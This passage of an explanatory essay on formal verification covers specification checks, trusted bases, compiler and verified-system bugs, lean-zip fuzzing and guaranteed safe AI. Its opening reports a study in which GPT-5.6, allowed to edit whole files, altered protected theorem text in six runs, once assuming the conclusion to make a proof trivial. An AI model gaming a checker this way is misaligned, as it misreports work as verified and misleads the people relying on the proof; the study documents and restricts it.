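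One study tested GPT-5.6 in five workflows on 12 broken proofs, with three runs each, or 180 runs in total. Isabelle accepted the final candidate in 144 runs, but in six of those the model had changed protected text. In one, it had added the theorem's conclusion to the theorem's assumptions, which made the proof trivial. All six came from the two workflows that let the model edit the whole file and try again after a failure.

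When the model could submit only the body of the proof, it produced no such changes and repaired the proof in 29 of 36 runs. The corresponding workflow with access to the whole file succeeded in 31 of 36, so the restriction reduced the number of repairs only slightly. CAPRI does not check whether the protected statement is right, so it also preserves a faulty one.

### Is one specification cheaper to check than many programs?

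Each of these checks moves the question of correctness to something else:

| Check | What somebody still has to get right |
|---|---|
| Known results | which results are correct |
| Mutation | the original program and the verdict on each survivor |
| Equivalence | the reference specification |
| Back-translation | the comparison with the original request |
| Consequences | which facts ought to follow |
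| Review | the reading |

Specifications are thus checked by tests and readers, which the verifier was supposed to replace for checking programs. Several checks help most when they rely on different sources. In *VerusEval*, the test cases and the equivalence proofs depend on the same references, so Wang and colleagues do not count agreement between them as independent confirmation.

Judges have an easier task when they check one specification instead of a stream of candidate programs. With a test suite as the oracle, the risk of a false accept grows with every wrong program that the search tries. The risk of an undetected fault in the specification does not grow as the search tries more programs, provided that the specification stays fixed.

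The work is also more useful when people reuse the specification. Amrollahi and colleagues make this argument for benchmarks, where experts can review a specification once and then use it to judge every new model. The same is true of a library function that programmers often rewrite for speed, since each new version has to meet the old specification.

Writing a specification may not save any effort for a single small patch. Reading a change of three lines is quicker than writing and reviewing 117 lines of conditions. A specification can also be harder to get right than the program, as Gemini's calculation for the circles was. If the requirements change every week, the author has to repeat the checks each time. A mistake in a shared specification is also more serious than a mistake in one program, because it can affect every program verified against it.

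The advantage disappears if a model searches for the specification too. A model that can keep submitting specifications until one passes the checks may end up with one that exploits gaps in those checks, just as a repair tool can end up with a patch that overfits its tests. *Verus-SpecGym* limits this risk by hiding most of its cases and judging only the final submission.

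## What can still fail in a program proved correct?

Suppose that the specification of Find is exactly what its author meant, and that Dafny made no mistake when it accepted the proof. Find can still crash or return a wrong result. The proof is about source code under Dafny's rules, while people run machine code on a physical computer. Everything that must be correct for the proof to apply to the running program is its trusted base. Besides the specification and the verifier, it includes:

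- the compiler, which translates the source code into machine code;
- the runtime, the code supplied with a language to allocate memory and read files;
- the operating system and the hardware;
- the model of the environment, meaning the developers' assumptions about how networks, disks and other programs behave.

### What the proof about Find assumes

| | In the proof | In a running program |
|---|---|---|
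| Integers | i can grow without limit | a signed 32-bit integer stops at 2,147,483,647 |
| Memory | nothing else changes the array during the search | another thread may write to it |
| Termination | the loop ends after at most `a.Length` passes | the program may run out of memory or time first |

Dafny's type `int` contains all the integers, and Dafny's compiler preserves this by letting numbers grow as large as memory allows. If a programmer rewrites Find in C with a 32-bit index to make it faster, i + 1 can overflow on a very long array, and the Dafny proof doesn't cover the new version. The programmer could instead declare a bounded integer type in Dafny, and the verifier would then also require a proof that i + 1 stays within the bound.

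The assumption about memory fails if a second thread writes a 7 at position 0 just after Find has passed it. Find may then return a later position, even though the first 7 is at position 0 by the time it returns.

A recursive function that provably terminates can still crash, because each unfinished call occupies stack memory, which is limited. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found this fault in Verdi, a system verified in Rocq. A recursive function generated from verified code went through a list of log entries. It overflowed the stack and crashed the leading server when another server, more than 500,000 requests behind, tried to catch up.

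Some projects publish their assumptions. The developers of the seL4 microkernel stated in 2009 that their proof assumed a correct C compiler, correct hand-written assembly code and correct hardware. For some processors, they later removed the compiler assumption by proving that the compiled binary matches the C code. The proof still assumes correct hardware, and users have to disable or trust any device that can write directly to memory.

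### Random tests of a verified compiler

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, measured how far people can trust compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which a program has no fixed meaning. Csmith avoids them all, so each of its programs has one correct result. The test then has three steps:

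1. Compile the same program with several compilers.
2. Run each version, which prints a checksum of the program's variables.
3. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and usually it is the one in the minority.

Comparing the results of one program built with several compilers needs no reference answer, though it would miss an error that all the compilers shared. Over three years, this method uncovered more than 325 bugs, which were reported to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

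One of the 11 was CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq. The researchers found several kinds of fault in it:

- Six bugs in the unverified front end, which reads the C code, produced wrong programs. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is 0 or 1, so the result should be 1, but the compiled program returned 0.
- Two bugs came from a gap in CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. The compiler put the number 44,432 into an instruction whose field has only 16 bits, which is too few for a signed number that large. The model omitted this limit, but the assembler, the next tool in the chain, caught the error.
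- A handful of other inputs crashed the compiler.

They found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes after about six years of processor time, though they had found bugs in this part of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to some of the front-end code that had failed. Ringer, First and their co-authors later wrote that the study had found no bugs in CompCert, but that is true only of the version under development in early 2011, and only of bugs that produce wrong code.

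Csmith could not generate floating-point arithmetic, recursion or dynamic memory at the time, so the clean result covers only part of C. The gap between compilers also did not last. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1. He found no fault in CompCert in either run. GCC failed only once in the first run, and neither GCC nor Clang failed in the second. By then, GCC and LLVM, which includes Clang, had fixed many bugs that Csmith had exposed, while CompCert's optimiser had reached the same standard without that help.

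A proof about source code can also fail when the compiler has no bug, because C leaves some choices to the compiler and a verification tool has to assume how each is made. Frama-C's *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011) describes compilers that laid out certain packed records differently, though none was wrong. Frama-C, an analyser for C programs, follows one of these conventions, so its conclusions may not hold for a program compiled under another.

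Writing and verifying machine-level code removes the compiler from the trusted base. A researcher at zkSecurity uses AI agents to write assembly code for RISC-V processors and prove it correct in Lean. The proof depends on a formal model of the processor's instructions, which may have gaps like the one in CompCert's model of the PowerPC.

### Where three verified systems failed

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes of distributed systems, in which several servers keep copies of the same data. IronFleet is verified in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar in Rocq. The researchers read the code, wrote test cases and used a fuzzer, a program that disturbs the network and the file system to provoke failures. They found 16 bugs:

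| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | the server treats part of a client's request as the whole request and crashes |
| Verification tools | 3 | the build tool reports success after the solver has crashed |
| Specification | 2 | a server that executes a request twice still verifies |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

The shim layer is the unverified code, usually a few hundred lines, that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Most of its bugs came from wrong beliefs about the operating system or the network. Verdi's developers assumed that one read from a connection returns a complete request, but it may return only the first part. Chapar's servers exchanged updates through UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, but their algorithm requires a reliable network. A duplicate of an old update could therefore overwrite a newer one.

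Another bug lost data permanently. Verdi's shim layer deleted the old snapshot of a server's state before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps left neither. The verified code had been proved correct on the assumption that the disk kept what the server had stored.

IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the server to disable its protection against duplicate requests, and the modified server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known of the omission and did not consider it a bug, since an application could remove duplicates itself. That design is reasonable only if the application's developers know about the omission.

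A more alarming combination of faults in the verification tools would have let any program pass, including one that asserted `false`. IronFleet came with a solver built for 64-bit machines and libraries built for 32-bit ones, so the solver crashed. The build tool stopped reading Dafny's output before the crash message and compiled the program as if it had been verified. A broken installation was enough to cause this false accept, without the unusual proof terms needed to trigger Lean's kernel bugs.

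For comparison, the researchers sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, where the verified systems had none. The researchers warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. The difference in protocol bugs is still good evidence for verification, since the researchers searched specifically for such bugs in all three verified systems.

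They also argue that a verified component can violate its specification only if it contains a mistake and the verification contains another that hides it. Two such mistakes rarely coincide by chance, but this protection, like that of two proof checkers, is weaker against a model that searches for such a pair.

### The verified compression library

In 2026 the same division appeared in a program written and proved by AI. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes an experiment by Kim Morrison of the Lean project. Claude, with little human guidance, converted zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, into a Lean program called lean-zip. The work had four stages:

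1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format.
2. The new version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude stated and proved its main properties as theorems.
4. It began a faster version, to be proved equivalent to the first. This stage was unfinished when de Moura wrote.

The main theorem concerns the round trip. For every sequence of bytes shorter than 1,024³ (about 1.07 billion) and every compression level,

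decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The size limit is a by-product of the proof. To show that a function terminates, Claude gave it "fuel", a counter that falls with each step, and chose an amount sufficient below that size. De Moura expects a human engineer would have removed the limit.

The theorem rules out any bug that would corrupt even one byte of a small file during compression and decompression. But it would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. It covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, not a damaged file or one built by an attacker. Evidence that lean-zip behaves like zlib on other files has to come from the tests or from other theorems.

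Kiran Gopinathan (2026) tested those other files in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the original C library from a copy of lean-zip, so that the claim of correctness would not discourage Claude, the agent doing the testing. Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel on the stripped copy for about 19 hours, executing the program 105,823,818 times on altered inputs. It also used tools that detect illegal memory accesses, and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib.

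The agent found two faults, both of which a ZIP file of 156 bytes could trigger.

The first was a denial of service, meaning an attacker could make the program stop working. A ZIP file has a header that gives the size of the compressed data. The code that reads archives, which had no theorems, passed this number to the memory allocator without comparing it with the actual size of the file. When the tiny file's header gave a size of several exabytes, lean-zip tried to allocate more memory than the computer had and crashed. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the number first.

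The second fault was in Lean's runtime, and affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes, where the extra 24 hold information about the array. This sum is computed with 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file claims the largest possible size, the result is

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps to 23

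The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes, less than the array's header needs, and then reads the file into that space, so the data spills into neighbouring memory. Attackers can sometimes use this kind of fault, called a heap buffer overflow, to take control of a program. A fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan wrote.

A single check on the size in the ZIP header would have prevented both failures in lean-zip, but other programs would still have been exposed to the runtime fault. A proof about Lean source code could not have revealed that fault, because it is in the allocator, which is C++ code that such proofs assume is correct.

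The agent found no memory errors in the rest of lean-zip. That is impressive for a program of this kind, but the proofs are only part of the reason. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, verified or not, and the agent credited Lean's type system. The experiment had no unverified Lean library for comparison. This kind of fuzzing also mainly detects crashes and illegal memory accesses, so it is a weak test of whether decompressed data is correct.

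Programmers who read the article disagreed about its title. Critics pointed out that the theorem is still true and that neither fault was in the code it covers. Repairing the runtime and adding a check to the archive code would not change the proof. Others replied that people run the whole program, and that knowing the flaw was in the runtime doesn't help someone whose computer has been taken over.

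The two sides were judging different claims. The faults count against the broader claim that lean-zip had no bugs, but not against the theorem, and Gopinathan agrees that both lay outside the proofs. De Moura states the theorem accurately in his article, but he also describes the result as converting production software "to a verified form". After the faults had become public, he still wrote in slides of 8 May (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*) that the AI had "proved the code correct", which a reader could easily take to include the part that opens ZIP files.

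### Properties that specifications leave out

The archive code failed because nobody had specified how it should handle a header containing false information. Specifications of what a program returns also often leave out how long it takes, how much memory it uses and what information it reveals while it runs. All three can be specified formally, but each requires the author to model more of the computer.

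**Running time.** The author can add a counter to the program and prove a limit on it. For Find, the new lines would be:

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int, ghost steps: nat)
  ensures steps <= a.Length
```

The keyword `ghost` marks a value that exists only for the proof, so the compiler leaves it out. The loop increases `steps` on every pass, and an extra invariant, `steps == i`, lets Dafny prove the limit. The counter measures passes through the loop, so a guarantee in seconds would need a model of the processor, including its caches, and of the other programs competing for it.

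**Memory use.** The README of kim-em's *lean-zip* warns that the functions that decompress data piece by piece do not limit their output, so a small hostile file could fill the memory or disk unless the calling program keeps count of the output. A specification could require the function to return either at most a given number of bytes or an error, but this would not limit the memory the program uses while producing that output. Verdi's proofs ignored the stack because it does not appear in the program's text. IronFleet's developers, by contrast, proved that every message fits into a UDP packet, and Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in IronFleet's shim layer.

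**Interference.** The same README lists a fault that depends on timing. When lean-zip extracts an archive, it creates a folder and then writes files into it. Between those steps, another user could replace the folder with a link to somewhere else. A specification can rule this out only if its model lets other programs act between any two steps.

**Information leaks.** Find reveals the position of x through its running time. A search for 7 makes no passes through the loop on [7, 4, 9] and two on [4, 9, 7], so anyone who can time the search learns something about the array. This is harmless for public data but serious in cryptography, where the array might hold part of a secret key. De Moura gives the usual requirement, constant-time execution, under which neither the branches a program takes nor the memory addresses it reads may depend on secrets.

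An ordinary postcondition cannot express this, because it describes one run and a leak is a difference between two. Let trace(a, x) be the list of branches taken and positions read during a search. If only the length of the array is public, the requirement is

trace(a, x) = trace(b, y) whenever a and b have the same length

Find violates it by stopping at the first match. A version that always reads every element and remembers the first match could satisfy it, but would be slower. A compiler might also notice that the later reads are unnecessary and restore the early exit, so either the proof has to cover the machine code or the compiler has to preserve the property. This is why de Moura wants Lean to have special sublanguages for reasoning about timing and memory layout. He describes such leaks as invisible to testing, which is true of tests that look only at results. Measuring many runs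 can expose some leaks but can't rule out the rest.

Even constant-time machine code may leak secrets on a processor whose timing depends on something the model omits. Each added property therefore extends the proof but also adds assumptions about the machine.

### Proofs about the physical world

Some researchers want to extend such guarantees from programs to their effects on the world. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach called "guaranteed safe AI". A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

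A robot arm gives a simple example. The specification is that the arm must not be moving when a person is less than 1 metre away. The world model has four assumptions: people approach at no more than 2 metres per second, the arm moves at no more than 1, it stops within 0.2 seconds, and its distance sensor is accurate to 0.1 metres. While the arm is stopping, the gap can shrink by at most

(2 + 1) × 0.2 = 0.6 metres

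If the arm begins to brake as soon as the sensor shows 1.7 metres, the true distance is at least 1.6 metres, and at least 1 metre remains when the arm stops. This is a valid proof. But if somebody runs towards the arm at 4 metres per second, the gap can shrink by a metre, to 0.6 metres, while the arm is still moving.

Andrew Dickson objected in the same year that proofs apply to symbols, and that any claim about the physical world is only as good as the model and measurements behind it. He doubts that adequate models are within reach for the dangers that worry people most, such as an AI system that helps create a pathogen. Nobody can simulate a human body, let alone a society, in enough detail to prove that an action will not harm it.

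Supporters reply that the guarantee was always meant to be relative to a model, as it is when engineers calculate the load on a bridge. A model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the safe side. The designer of the robot arm could assume a running speed of 10 metres per second and accept an arm that stops more often. The system can also use sensors to check events against the model and shut down when the two differ. Supporters add that many useful guarantees don't require a model of everything, because they concern narrower systems such as a power grid or a machine that must refuse certain orders.

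The disagreement is therefore mostly about which dangers can be modeled cautiously enough to trust the model and precisely enough to permit useful actions. The older field studies offer some support to each side. Verdi's and Chapar's developers misjudged an environment made entirely of software, with written documentation, and a hospital or a city is much harder to describe. But written assumptions can be tested. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed only at the boundary between verified and unverified parts, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

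Progress since 2024 has been uneven across the three parts. Britain's research agency ARIA set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop the approach. Models have also become far better at finding proofs, which makes the verifier's part easier. A better prover could have verified the robot arm in less time, but the proof would still have relied on the same figure for how fast people move.
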